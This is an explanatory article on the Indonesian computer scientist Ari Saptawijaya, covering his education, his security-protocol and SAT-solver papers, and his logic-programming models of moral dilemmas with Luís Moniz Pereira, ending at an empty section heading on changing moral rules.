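# Ari Saptawijaya: his career and research in logic programming and machine ethics

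## Education and first research in logic, to 2010

Ari Saptawijaya is an Indonesian computer scientist at the Faculty of Computer Science of Universitas Indonesia. He works on machine ethics, the study of how to enable machines to make moral decisions. His best-known publication is the book *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016), written with the Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. They express moral principles as logic programs, which are sets of rules from which a computer derives answers to queries. Saptawijaya trained in computer science and logic, and his first papers, from 2005 and 2006, deal with security protocols. In 2010, after he had begun to publish on morality with Pereira, he also worked on the speed of programs that solve logical formulas.

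### Degrees

Ari Saptawijaya's faculty profile at Universitas Indonesia lists a first degree in computer science from that university, a master's from the Technische Universität (TU) Dresden and a doctorate from Universidade Nova de Lisboa. The author's note in *Programming Machine Ethics* dates the master's, in Computational Logic, to 2004 and the doctorate to 2015.

In its call for students, *International Masters Program in COMPUTATIONAL LOGIC*, Dresden's International Center for Computational Logic offered a two-year course in English, with classes in subjects including logic and constraint programming, knowledge representation, proof theory and planning, and a research thesis at the end. Dresden ran the degree jointly with TU Wien and Nova de Lisboa, Pereira's university. Dresden gave Pereira an honorary doctorate in 2006, a year before he and Saptawijaya published their first paper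 together.

### Logic programs and abduction

A logic program consists of rules of the form "H if B". H, the head, is a single statement, and B, the body, is a list of conditions that must all hold. A rule with an empty body is a fact, and its head holds unconditionally. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira give the example rule that a man is a child's father if he is married to the child's mother. The rule is wrong about stepfathers, but the computer will still apply it to them, because it derives whatever follows from the program's rules, whether or not they are correct.

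A user runs the program by giving it a query. The computer looks for a rule whose head matches the query, treats the conditions in the rule's body as new queries, and repeats this until it reaches facts.

A condition may have "not" in front of it. This is called default negation, and the computer treats "not p" as true when it cannot show that p is true. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it lists no 3.15 to Dresden, they conclude that no such train runs.

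Abduction is reasoning from an observation or goal back to hypotheses, drawn from a set of abducibles, that would explain or achieve it. Saptawijaya and Pereira define an abducible in *Towards Practical Tabled Abduction Usable in Decision Making* as a statement with no rules of its own, whose truth value is initially open. The computer may assume it true or false, as the query requires. "Not" before an abducible marks an assumption that it is false, which is different from default negation. Integrity constraints, which are rules with "false" as their head, limit these assumptions. Since false never holds, the conditions in a constraint's body can never all hold together.

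Saptawijaya and Pereira illustrate abduction with an agent that notices smoke, which either fire or tear gas could have caused. Here are their two rules with one constraint added:

```
smoke ← fire.
smoke ← tear_gas.
false ← tear_gas, not sore_eyes.
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Fire and tear gas are the only abducibles. The query is "smoke".

The computer can use the first rule to explain the smoke by assuming fire, and it satisfies the constraint by assuming that there is no tear gas. It can also use the second rule and assume tear gas. But no rule or fact in the program implies sore eyes, so "not sore_eyes" is true by default. Both conditions of the constraint then hold, so the computer has to discard tear gas as an explanation, which leaves fire as the only answer.

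Adding the fact "sore_eyes" stops the constraint from blocking tear gas, so the computer returns two possible explanations instead of one. The earlier conclusion that there was a fire no longer follows. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, but new information often does in ordinary life and in ethics, where a rule holds until somebody points out an exception.

In the original example, the agent then calls the firefighters if the explanation is fire and seeks police protection if it is tear gas. An abducible can also be an action. In that case, the agent uses abduction to find something to do, and the integrity constraints rule out what it must not do. Pereira and Saptawijaya's moral programs rely on abducibles of this second kind.

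### Security protocols: the work with Corin and Etalle

Saptawijaya's earliest publication in the computer science bibliography dblp is a two-page conference paper from 2005, written with Ricardo Corin and Sandro Etalle. A longer version appeared that October in the workshop proceedings *Applications of Constraint Satisfaction and Programming to Computer Security Problems*, edited by Bella, Bistarelli and colleagues (2005). All three were then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They published the full account, *A Logic for Constraint-based Security Protocol Analysis*, in 2006. By then Saptawijaya was affiliated with the University of Indonesia, but according to a footnote he did part of the work while at Twente. Neither the workshop version nor the 2006 paper gives his position at Twente.

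A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which parties on an open network establish, for instance, a shared secret key. Such a protocol can fail even if nobody breaks the encryption, because an attacker may replay or redirect messages. In the usual model, from Dolev and Yao, the attacker controls the whole network, intercepting everything honest parties send and supplying everything they receive. The attacker can build any message from the material gathered so far but cannot decrypt without the key.

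At each step this attacker can choose from infinitely many messages. To avoid listing them, the tool uses constraint solving, which Millen and Shmatikov had introduced for this purpose. The tool leaves the message as a variable and records only that the attacker must be able to construct it. The resulting symbolic trace can represent infinitely many concrete runs.

These tools searched well, but users had difficulty specifying what to search for. To test authentication, the user left one party out of the scenario and checked whether the other could still finish. To test secrecy, the user added a fictitious party who waited for the secret. Corin and colleagues replaced these tricks with PS-LTL (pronounced "pastel"), a temporal logic in which every operator refers to the past: Y for "at the previous step", O for "once", H for "always so far" and S for "since". Its basic statements are learn(m),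 which holds when the attacker can derive the message m, and markers with which a party records that it has started a run, received all the data for it, or ended it.

Their main example is a version of the Andrew Secure RPC protocol, in which *a* and *b* already share a long-term key. First *a* sends her name and a fresh random number. Then *b* returns the number together with a new session key, both encrypted under the long-term key. Finally *a* sends the number back encrypted under the session key. The weakest form of authentication, aliveness, comes out as

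```
end(B, A, responder, …) → O start(A, B′, R′)
```

This formula means that if B finishes a run as responder, apparently with A, then A once started a run, with some partner B′ and in some role R′. Replacing B′ with B gives a stronger property, weak agreement. An even stronger property also requires that A acted as initiator and that both parties hold the same data. The protocol fails even the weakest of these properties. In a scenario with two sessions, the tool found an attack similar to one that Lowe had published in 1996, and it found none on Lowe's repaired version. Checking a formula for freshness, which forbids a party to complete two runs with the same session key, revealed much the same flaw, since *a* could use one key twice, once as initiator and once as responder.

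Simple secrecy can be expressed as "not learn(k)". The operators for the past are needed for perfect forward secrecy, which requires that a leak of the long-term key not expose session keys from earlier runs. Under the formula, if the attacker has the long-term key now and an earlier run ended with its session key still secret, the attacker must not have that session key now. The Andrew protocol fails this requirement because it sends the session key encrypted with the long-term key.

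All these formulas are true or false of a concrete run, whereas the tools produce symbolic traces. The decision procedure closes that gap. For a given symbolic trace it decides whether the property holds in every concrete run that the trace represents. It does so by negating the property and looking for a counterexample:

1. It removes the temporal operators by unrolling them along the trace. "Yφ", for example, becomes φ evaluated on the trace without its last event.
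2. What remains is a combination of equations between terms and constraints of the form "the attacker can build m from K", some of them negated.
3. It searches for values of the variables that satisfy the whole combination. If it finds them, it has found an attack.

The negated constraints are the hard part, because the computer must find values for which the attacker *cannot* derive m. Corin and colleagues give each variable a fresh constant, unrelated to anything else in the run. If the attacker can still derive m, no other choice of values will prevent it. This method works only when m contains no variables, which was enough for every property in the paper.

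The procedure is sound and complete, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when the trace permits one. This theorem covers only scenarios with a fixed number of sessions, so it does not show that a protocol is safe under unlimited use. The language also cannot count events, so it cannot capture some replay attacks, and an anonymous reviewer noticed that the formula for forward secrecy does not cover sessions that get stuck before they end. Checks were also slower than with the group's older program. Checking aliveness took 2.48 seconds against 0.06 on the flawed protocol, and 11.91 seconds against 0.08, about 150 times as long, on the repaired one. This is tolerable for a designer debugging a small protocol, and the Prolog implementation had already been run on more than twenty protocols from a standard library.

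At least one paper from outside the group, *Safely composing security protocols*, uses a fragment of PS-LTL to define the properties for which its main theorem holds. According to the theorem, a protocol that is secure alone stays secure when run alongside others, provided that no encrypted part of a message from one protocol could be mistaken for part of a message from another.

### SAT solvers: the work with Manthey and Hölldobler

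Saptawijaya published his first paper with Pereira in 2007. An R&D World report on their joint research placed him at Universitas Indonesia in Depok. By March 2010 he was at TU Dresden, where he was one of two staff members supervising Norbert Manthey's student project, *Memory Hierarchy Utilization of a SAT Solver*, under the professors Hermann Härtig and Steffen Hölldobler (Manthey, 2010). He and Manthey then wrote a workshop paper on the same subject, both giving TU Dresden's International Center for Computational Logic as their address.

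A SAT solver searches for a way to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true member. The solver guesses a value and works out what follows. When all but one member of a clause are false, the last must be true, an inference called unit propagation. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the same mistake, goes back and tries again. Engineers encode problems such as hardware verification in this form, sometimes with millions of variables.

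In *Towards Improving the Resource Usage of SAT solvers*, Manthey and Saptawijaya studied how well this search used the processor, without changing the search itself. They took 40 industrial problems from the 2009 SAT competition, each of which their solver could finish within 45 minutes, and sampled four hardware events over 9.5 hours of running: total cycles, stalled cycles, and hits and misses in the level 2 cache, the small, fast memory between the processor and main memory.

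The processor was waiting 82% of the time. Unit propagation took about 92% of all cycles, and the problem there was how the solver stored its clauses. It kept each clause's head, which held the clause's size and a pointer, separately from its members, so visiting a clause could require two accesses to main memory. Another quarter of the running time went to maintaining the lists that record which clauses to revisit when a variable gets a value. Whenever the solver removed a clause from one of these lists, it moved all the later entries forward by one.

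They tried a series of repairs, with these effects on running time when applied separately:

| Change | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Store four members of each clause in its head | up to 19% less |
| The same, with clause heads packed closely in memory | 23% less |
| Store head and members together in one array | 21% less |
| Fetch clauses into the cache before the solver needs them | 12% less |
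| Close gaps in the lists only when propagation stops | 23% less |
| Reuse working memory in conflict analysis | 4% less |
| Compress the stored truth values | no change |
| Replace the lists with linked lists | 20% more |

The best combination cut the total to 39.7% of the original cycles, making the solver about two and a half times as fast. This is the "60% speedup" in the paper. None of the changes altered the order of the search, so the whole gain came from better use of the hardware. The improved solver still spent 72% of its time waiting.

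The paper also compares their solver with PrecoSAT, a rival that wasted 77% of its time on memory, nearly as large a share as theirs. PrecoSAT still solved 39 of the 40 problems in a third of the time their unimproved version needed. A better search algorithm therefore saved at least as much time as all the memory repairs together.

dblp lists a second paper on the subject from the same year, by Hölldobler, Manthey and Saptawijaya, at LPAR, a conference on logic in programming and artificial intelligence, which met that year in Yogyakarta. Hölldobler later took an interest in the moral work too: in 2017 he taught a course in Dresden, the International Center for Computational Logic's *Programming Machine Ethics*, on Pereira and Saptawijaya's book.

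## First work with Luís Moniz Pereira on moral dilemmas, 2007 to 2012

Pereira works on logic programming and knowledge representation. He became the founding president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1984, according to *Machine Ethics*, the association's notice for one of his later books.

Pereira and Saptawijaya presented *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* at a Portuguese AI conference in Guimarães in December 2007. The paper had room for the rules of only two moral dilemmas. They later published two longer versions under the same title. The journal article, which went online in August 2009, adds a second moral doctrine, and the chapter in the Cambridge volume *Machine Ethics* (2011) prints the rules for all six dilemmas they had programmed.

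### What they said the work was for

In early 2009 Pereira and Saptawijaya summarised the project for other logic programmers in a newsletter article, *Computational Modelling of Morality*. They gave two reasons for modelling morality on a computer. The first was to understand it better. A working model could help cognitive scientists extract the principles people apply in a dilemma, and could also be used in software that teaches morality to children. The second was that machines increasingly act on people's behalf, in health care for example, and will face moral dilemmas when they do. They called the trolley programs a "preliminary attempt", and their long-term goal was a general toolkit in which users could write any moral rule they chose.

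Coverage for the general public was more dramatic. R&D World's *Moral Machines* (2009) opened with Skynet and HAL, then quoted the two researchers calling the ability to compute moral decisions "an indispensable requirement" for such machines. It also described giving each outcome a moral weight as the next step, although the program already ranked outcomes by the number of deaths. On the same day, 2 September, the Portuguese newspaper *Jornal i* published an interview with Pereira, with a headline that translates as "the computer is also capable of having morals". The blog post *More on Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009) lists the interview beside the papers.

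### The trolley cases and the two doctrines

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A trolley whose driver has fainted is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. Three variants matter most here:

- **Bystander.** Hank can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man.
- **Footbridge.** Ian can shove a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The man will die and his body will stop the trolley.
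- **Loop.** Ned can turn the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one. A heavy man is standing on the loop, and hitting him will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape.

The Doctrine of Double Effect holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good end but not as a means to it. Hank may therefore throw the switch, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Ian may not shove the man, because he needs the man's body to stop the trolley. Ned may not throw his switch either, because without the man on the loop the trolley would come back round and hit the five.

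Many moral philosophers think that Ned may throw the switch, and Frances Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect is meant to explain why. Under the doctrine, a person may act because a harm will occur, but not in order to make it occur. On Kamm's account, turning the trolley removes the original threat to the five but creates a new one, because the trolley would return around the loop. Hitting the man removes the new threat. Ned therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

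Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate this by comparing Loop with a case where the loop is empty and Ned, after throwing the switch, would also have to shove a man onto the loop. The shove's only purpose is to get the man hit, so the Doctrine of Triple Effect forbids it. The doctrine also forbids Ian's shove and, like the older doctrine, allows Hank to throw the switch.

### How ACORDA reaches a verdict

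ACORDA is a system for "prospective" logic programming, which Pereira had developed with Gonçalo Lopes. The computer works out what would follow from each available action before it chooses one. For a moral dilemma it goes through three steps:

1. The possible actions are the abducibles. The computer assumes each one and derives its consequences, which gives one scenario per action.
2. An integrity constraint, "false if intentional killing", discards every scenario that contains an intentional killing.
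3. An a posteriori preference, a rule that ranks the remaining scenarios by their consequences, keeps the one with fewer deaths.

In slightly simplified notation, the Bystander program looks like this:

```
end(die(5)) ← watch.
turn_side ← throw_switch.
kill(1) ← turn_side, on_side(X), human(X).
end(saved, unintended(N)) ← turn_side, kill(N).
```

The program also contains the facts that John is human and is on the side track. If Hank watches, five people die. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns and kills John, and the scenario ends with five people saved and one unintended killing. Neither scenario violates the constraint. The preference then compares five deaths with one and deletes watching, so the answer is to throw the switch. With five people on the side track, the answer would be to watch, because the rule settles a tie in favour of doing nothing.

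The Footbridge program has two rules for how a rescue can end:

```
end(saved, unintended(N)) ← stop_train(X), object(X), kill(N).
end(saved, intended(N)) ← stop_train(X), human(X), kill(N).
```

When Ian shoves John, a human stops the trolley, so the program labels the killing "intended" and the constraint rules out the scenario. The only option left is to watch, and five people die. If the program had counted deaths before applying the constraint, it would have chosen shoving John, which kills one person instead of five.

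Pereira and Saptawijaya then put a heavy rock on the bridge next to John. The program chose to shove the rock, which kills nobody. In a further variant, either John or the rock is on the bridge, and the program covers both possibilities at once. The general preference fails here because it compares every scenario with every other, so it would rank shoving the rock above watching even when only John is on the bridge and Ian has no rock to shove. They replaced it with a special rule that deletes any scenario in which five people die while a rock is within Ian's reach.

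For the Doctrine of Triple Effect, they redefined intentional killing so that this version of Loop forbids any ending in which Ned has *placed* a man on the track. If a man is already there, the program can inspect the scenario and find that something will stop the trolley, without assuming any further action. If the loop is empty, the program would also have to assume that Ned shoves a man onto it, which the constraint forbids. The program therefore turns the trolley when a man is already on the loop and watches when the loop is empty.

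### What the match with the surveys is worth

Marc Hauser and John Mikhail had put such dilemmas to people from many backgrounds. Most respondents gave the same verdicts, which fitted the Doctrine of Double Effect, although they could not explain them. Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed six of the cases: the three above, a man standing in front of a heavy object that stops the trolley (permissible), a switch that drops a heavy man onto the track (impermissible), and a switch that brings down a whole footbridge with a man on it (permissible). Using the doctrine, the programs reached the majority verdict in all six.

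The match with the survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Pereira and Saptawijaya chose the doctrine for its fit with the survey results and defined an "appropriate" decision as the one most people make. They also knew the six answers when they wrote the rules. The match shows that a few lines of logic can express the doctrine and that the programs run as intended. Testing whether the model predicts moral judgment would require running it, unchanged, on cases it was not written for. Agreement with a majority also could not show that the doctrine is correct. In the Loop case, the respondents side with double effect and many philosophers with triple effect, and the programs can produce either verdict. Saptawijaya and Pereira later wrote that they did not intend to defend the doctrines or resolve the dilemmas.

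### Who decides that a killing is intentional

Three computer scientists in Paris, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, made the most direct published criticism in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). They reprint the Bystander and Footbridge rules and object that the program is "told" whether a killing is intentional. The programmer decides this when labelling the killing. Each new case therefore needs a new program, and two programmers could label the same facts differently without either breaking a rule. Berreby and colleagues conclude that the approach does not provide the general framework its inventors wanted.

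Berreby and colleagues go too far when they also say that the program states the link between an action and its consequences instead of inferring it. In the Bystander rules, the switch only turns the trolley, and John's death follows from his being on the side track. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) recommends this encoding over a cruder one in which the death is the direct effect of pulling the lever.

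The weak point is how killings are labelled intentional or unintentional. In Bystander, a rule declares the killing unintended. The other five cases, under double effect, share a test by which a killing is intentional if a human body stops or slows the trolley. Swapping the man for a rock changes the verdict, as it should, but the test ignores whether anyone needed the body to stop the trolley. If the man on Hank's side track were heavy enough to slow the trolley after it had turned, his death would count as intentional under the Footbridge test, although the five were already safe.

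Berreby and colleagues instead derive the verdict from causes, without labels for intention. Their program describes one track on which both pushing and switching are possible. An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event or brings about a good one. When the agent pushes the onlooker, the crash that kills the onlooker stops the train and so prevents the crash with the five. When the agent throws the switch, the switch itself prevents that crash, and the death on the side track does not prevent anything.

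This handles both cases with the same rules, but Berreby and colleagues treat using a harm as a means and intending it as the same thing, so their program cannot express the Doctrine of Triple Effect. They leave that for future work. Saptawijaya and Pereira later adopted a more general test of their own, which checks whether the goal would have been reached without the harm.

### Moral verdicts under uncertainty

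In the ACORDA programs, every consequence is certain. Pereira and Saptawijaya dropped that assumption in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2012), written with The Anh Han, then a colleague at Nova de Lisboa. They combined abduction with P-log, a language for rules with probabilities. They presented the result as a proof of principle and said it was not a proposal for building ethics into machines, though it could be a starting point for one.

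In their revised Bystander case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4. The chance that all five die is 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get about 0.54 deaths, compares that with the one certain death on the side track, and selects watching over throwing the switch. If the risk of dying despite help is 0.6 instead, the product is 1.27 and the program selects throwing the switch.

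The calculation leaves out every outcome in which some, but not all, of the five die. With the first set of numbers, each person dies with probability 0.64, so watching leads to 3.2 deaths on average. A rule that actually minimized expected deaths would require throwing the switch both times.

A revised Footbridge case gives Ian a selfish motive. He can shove a man who may land near the switch, survive and turn the trolley, but may later take revenge on Ian. The program scores revenge at −10 and the death of all five at −5. If Ian puts the chance of revenge at 60%, he stands by, even if the five are certain to die otherwise and the man, once shoved, is certain to survive and turn the trolley. The program has no constraint against intentional killing, so the scores alone determine his choice.

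Han and colleagues also return to Loop and argue that Ned still kills intentionally even if the man might jump clear, because Ned would not throw the switch unless he hoped the man's body would slow the trolley. This is hard to reconcile with Kamm's claim that Ned need not aim at the collision.

The jury example is about judging an action rather than choosing one. A man has died on the side track, and a witness saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The jurors must decide whether Ian shoved the man intentionally. Two facts could point to an accident: Ian may have been running, and the bridge may have been slippery. Each has a prior probability of 0.4. The program returns "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95, "not guilty" if it is below 0.6, and no verdict in between.

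The paper supplies the probability of an intentional shove for each combination of the two facts:

| | Bridge slippery | Bridge not slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Ian running | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Ian not running | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Suppose the jurors learn that the bridge was slippery but do not know whether Ian was running. The program weights the two figures in the first column by the chance of each:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.29

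This is below 0.6, so the verdict is not guilty. If they learn instead that the bridge was not slippery, the same calculation on the second column gives 0.802 (the paper prints 0.79). That is too high to acquit and too low to convict, so the jurors need more evidence. If they then learn that Ian was not running, the figure rises to 0.97 and the verdict becomes guilty.

Han and colleagues say that the example does not capture the full complexity of a court, and its probabilities are invented. The paper does not discuss how close the program comes to giving no verdict when there is no evidence about either fact. The probability of an intentional shove is then 0.597, so the program acquits Ian by a margin of 0.003. If the prior probability that he was running were 0.39 instead of 0.4, the program would give no verdict.

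## Doctoral research in Lisbon, to 2015

Each ACORDA program covered one dilemma and needed its own rules for what counts as an intentional killing. In his doctorate at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, Saptawijaya looked for more general techniques. His thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), examines how well logic programming suits machine ethics, especially when a program combines several kinds of reasoning. Other researchers had already built moral programs in logic programming systems, but Saptawijaya argues that they had not used some features that moral reasoning seems to need.

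One group of contributions is technical. It consists of methods for abduction and updating that store earlier answers, a way to run the two together, and a procedure for evaluating counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had some event been different. The other group applies logic programming to four moral topics:

- whether an action is permissible under the Doctrines of Double and Triple Effect, using integrity constraints and a posteriori preferences
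- moral judgment under uncertainty, using probabilities
- moral updating, in which an agent adopts new moral rules that may override its current ones
- whether an action is permissible, and how to justify it, using counterfactuals

The first two topics go back to the ACORDA programs and the 2012 paper with Han. The last two needed new software.

A doctoral grant from Portugal's Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia supported the work. Saptawijaya kept his affiliation with Universitas Indonesia. His papers from 2013 and 2014 list his Lisbon address as CENTRIA, a centre for artificial intelligence. His 2015 papers, such as *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, written with Pereira, list it as NOVA LINCS, the Lisbon university's laboratory for computer science and informatics.

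### Tabling and TABDUAL

Tabling stores computed answers so that a Prolog system can reuse them instead of repeating the whole derivation each time the same query comes up. Saptawijaya and Pereira built their systems in XSB Prolog, which has unusually extensive support for tabling.

An ordinary answer is easy to reuse because it depends only on the program, whereas an abductive solution also depends on what the computer has already assumed. If q is true on the assumption a, the computer cannot reuse that solution in a derivation that has already assumed a to be false. Contextual abduction starts from earlier assumptions and must stay consistent with them. *Tabled Abduction in Logic Programs* (Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2013) presented TABDUAL, a system that makes tabling work for contextual abduction.

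Saptawijaya and Pereira (2014), in *Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abductions and Updates*, illustrate the idea with three rules, in which a and b are the abducibles:

```
q ← a.
s ← b, q.
t ← s, q.
```

Suppose the user asks for q, s and t in that order. The computer answers q by assuming a, and stores [a]. For s it first assumes b, then needs q. It finds [a] in the table, adds it to the current context [b], and stores [a, b] as the solution for s. For t it takes [a, b] from the table and then needs q again. The context already contains a, so the solution stays [a, b]. Reusing the stored solutions avoids little work here, but q could have a long body that takes a lot of computation to work through each time.

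TABDUAL rewrites the program before running it. In slightly simplified notation, the result includes:

```
q_ab([a]).
q(I, O) ← q_ab(E), produce(O, I, E).
s_ab(E) ← q([b], E).
t_ab(E) ← s([], C), q(C, E).
```

The versions ending in "ab" store solutions regardless of what will use them. The two-argument version of q reuses these solutions. Its arguments are I, the input context (the assumptions made so far), and O, the output context (the assumptions afterwards). "Produce" merges the stored solution E with I, and fails if they contradict each other. If the input context contains "not a", "produce" rejects [a], and the computer looks for another stored solution.

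Negated goals need a further device. The obvious way to make t false is to find every abductive solution for t and then rule them all out together. TABDUAL instead writes "dual" rules, which say directly how a statement can fail. The technique comes from ABDUAL, an earlier system by Alferes, Pereira and Swift, described in *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models via Tabled Dual Programs* (2003). Leaving out the contexts, the dual rules for the small program are:

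```
not_t ← not_s.
not_t ← not_q.
not_s ← not_b.
not_s ← not_q.
not_q ← not_a.
```

To solve not_t, the computer tries not_s and finds a solution by assuming that b is false. It looks for the other solution, that a is false, only if needed.

For a statement with several rules to be false, all of them must fail, and the contexts keep the assumptions consistent. For example, a library might close at weekends, and on weekdays when the librarians strike. For it to be open, the first rule must fail, so the computer assumes a weekday. The second rule would fail at a weekend or without a strike, but the context now excludes a weekend, so the only solution is a weekday without a strike.

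### EVOLP/R, and why they joined the two systems

EVOLP/R handles updating, the addition of newer facts or rules that override older ones. It simplifies EVOLP, a language in which logic programs can change their own rules, by allowing updates only to fluents, statements whose truth can change over time. Every fluent has a complement, and asserting the complement later makes the fluent false. If "foggy" becomes true at time 1 and its complement at time 5, a query for "foggy" succeeds for time 3 but fails for time 6.

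The system can also switch whole rules on and off. It gives each rule a name, which is a fluent, and adds the name to the rule's conditions. Asserting the name activates the rule. The programmer must therefore write all the rules in advance.

EVOLP/R uses incremental tabling, a feature of XSB that corrects the affected entries in a table when a fact changes, without recomputing the rest. New facts wait in a queue until someone makes a query, when the system applies those dated up to the query time. The first version, from 2013, stored answers together with the query time, so it could not easily reuse them for the same question at another time. The second version records only the time at which a fluent became true.

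An agent that chooses actions by abduction also keeps learning new facts, so it needs both systems. The joint version of 2014 gives every statement three extra arguments: an input context, an output context and the time from which it holds. Its weakness was that it let the computer assume an abducible only if the program contained a reason to expect it, and the table then stored single abducibles instead of the complete solutions that make TABDUAL useful. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, removed that condition and restored the tabling of complete solutions. The 2014 paper left experimental evaluation of the joint system to future work.

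### QUALM and counterfactuals

QUALM adds counterfactuals to the joint system. *Welcoming "Programming Machine Ethics"* (2016), an announcement by the Prolog toolmaker InterProlog, traces the name to the phrase "No morality without qualm" and describes the system as experimental and open source.

Ordinary rules cannot evaluate a counterfactual by themselves. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so any claim about what would have followed from an event that never happened would be true. The computer has to change the event and derive what follows. Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals does this in three steps and computes a probability. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya keep the steps but drop the probabilities, so a counterfactual is either valid or not.

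One of their examples is a forest fire that followed lightning. Either a barbecue or lightning could have started the fire, the lightning came from a storm, and the leaves were dry. The question is whether the forest would have burned without the lightning.

1. **Abduction.** The computer explains what actually happened, the lightning and the fire. One explanation is a storm and no barbecue. It adds this to the program as fact, which fixes the background.
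2. **Action.** It adds a condition to the rule "lightning if storm" that allows an update to block it, then makes that update. There is now no lightning, although the storm is still there.
3. **Prediction.** It checks whether the fire still follows from the changed program. It does not, so the counterfactual "without the lightning, there would have been no fire" is valid.

A storm together with a barbecue would also explain the observations. In that case the forest burns anyway, so the counterfactual is not valid. The answer depends on which explanation the computer fixes in the first step, and the programmer has to supply constraints or preferences for choosing one.

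QUALM makes the change in the past without erasing anything that happened later. If the fire happened at time 1 and the present is time 2, QUALM dates the hypothetical update 1.01 and can cancel it with another update at 1.02. An agent can therefore reconsider an old decision using what it knows now.

### The test for double effect

Pereira and Saptawijaya reduce the Doctrine of Double Effect to the question of whether the goal would still have been achieved if the harm had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means and the action is impermissible. If so, the harm was a side effect and the doctrine permits the action.

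They apply the test to two wartime bombings from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Terror bombing kills civilians to terrorize the enemy into ending the war. The war would go on without the deaths, so the bombing is impermissible. Tactical bombing ends the war by destroying a military target, but also kills civilians nearby. The war would still end without those deaths, so the bombing is permissible.

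They add a second counterfactual for the Doctrine of Triple Effect: if nobody had pushed the man onto the track, the trolley would not have hit him. In the ordinary Loop case, the man is already on the track and nobody pushes him, so the counterfactual is not valid and turning the trolley is permissible. When the agent has to push a man onto an empty loop, the counterfactual is valid and the action is impermissible. The program reaches the verdicts Kamm wants by checking whether the agent put the man there, but her distinction is about the agent's reasons, which the program does not represent.

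### The foggy Loop

The example that makes most use of QUALM is a Loop case in fog. The agent sees only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. The program describes what the agent believes. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```
turned ← divert.
hit(Y) ← turned, on_side(Y).
saved ← straight, turned.
saved ← loop, hit(Y), heavy(Y).
straight ← foggy.
loop ← not foggy.
foggy.
on_side(man).
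heavy(man).
```

The goal is "saved", meaning that the five survive, and the abducible is "divert".

While the fog lasts, the program implies that the side track is straight. Under the first "saved" rule, diverting the trolley is enough to save the five. The trolley also hits the man. QUALM then fixes the diversion as background, imposes the change that the trolley does not hit him, and evaluates the goal again. The first "saved" rule does not involve the man, so the five still survive. His death is a side effect, so diverting the trolley is permissible under double effect, as in the Bystander case.

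When the fog lifts, an update makes "foggy" false, and the program now implies that the side track is a loop. Only the second "saved" rule applies, and it requires the trolley to hit something heavy enough to stop it. When QUALM again imposes the condition that the trolley does not hit the man, the goal fails, so his death is now a means and the same action is impermissible.

To test whether the agent can justify having diverted the trolley, Pereira and Saptawijaya put one counterfactual inside another: had the agent known about the loop, the five would have survived even without the diversion. QUALM evaluates the inner counterfactual as invalid, because nothing else in the program saves the five. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that the alternative would have been morally no better than what happened, and that the decision was permissible given what the agent knew. The first half of this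 defence is hard to reconcile with the doctrine of double effect. Under that doctrine, an agent who knew about the loop would have had to let the five die, however many lives the diversion saved, so it is the agent's ignorance that excuses the diversion.

Pereira and Saptawijaya base a second defence on Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualism allows justified exceptions to moral principles, and they treat triple effect as an exception to double effect.

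In a sequel, the man turns out to be too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the loop, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit this man, and they again invoke triple effect to excuse the push. But under their printed rules, the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, so the five survive whether or not the trolley hits the man. His death is therefore a side effect, and the push can be excused without triple effect.

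### What the programmer still has to supply

The counterfactual test partly answers Berreby and colleagues' objection that the programmer tells the program which killings are intentional. No rule in the foggy Loop labels a killing as intentional. One program covers two cases, and changing one fact reverses the verdict. The test also corrects the fault in the older Footbridge rules. The man in the fog is heavy enough to stop the trolley, but his death still counts as a side effect as long as the track is straight.

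The programmer still decides what counts as the harm and the goal, and writes the causal rules that link them, which determine the verdict. If someone encoded the Loop case with the rule "the five survive if the trolley turns", leaving out the collision, the test would classify the harm as a side effect and permit the action. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that counterfactuals need a less finely crafted description of a case than integrity constraints do. They may be right, but the description must still include the step by which the harm brings about the goal.

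The programmer also has to choose the right counterfactual, because the test doesn't specify which one to use. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the killings by either one are enough to terrorize the enemy. If the programmer asks only about the killings by the first country, the test classes them as a side effect, because the war would still have ended without them as a result of the killings by the second. The same happens if the programmer asks only about the second country. Pereira and Saptawijaya get the intended verdict, that the bombing is impermissible, by asking what would have happened if neither country had killed any civilians.

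### Changing the moral rules

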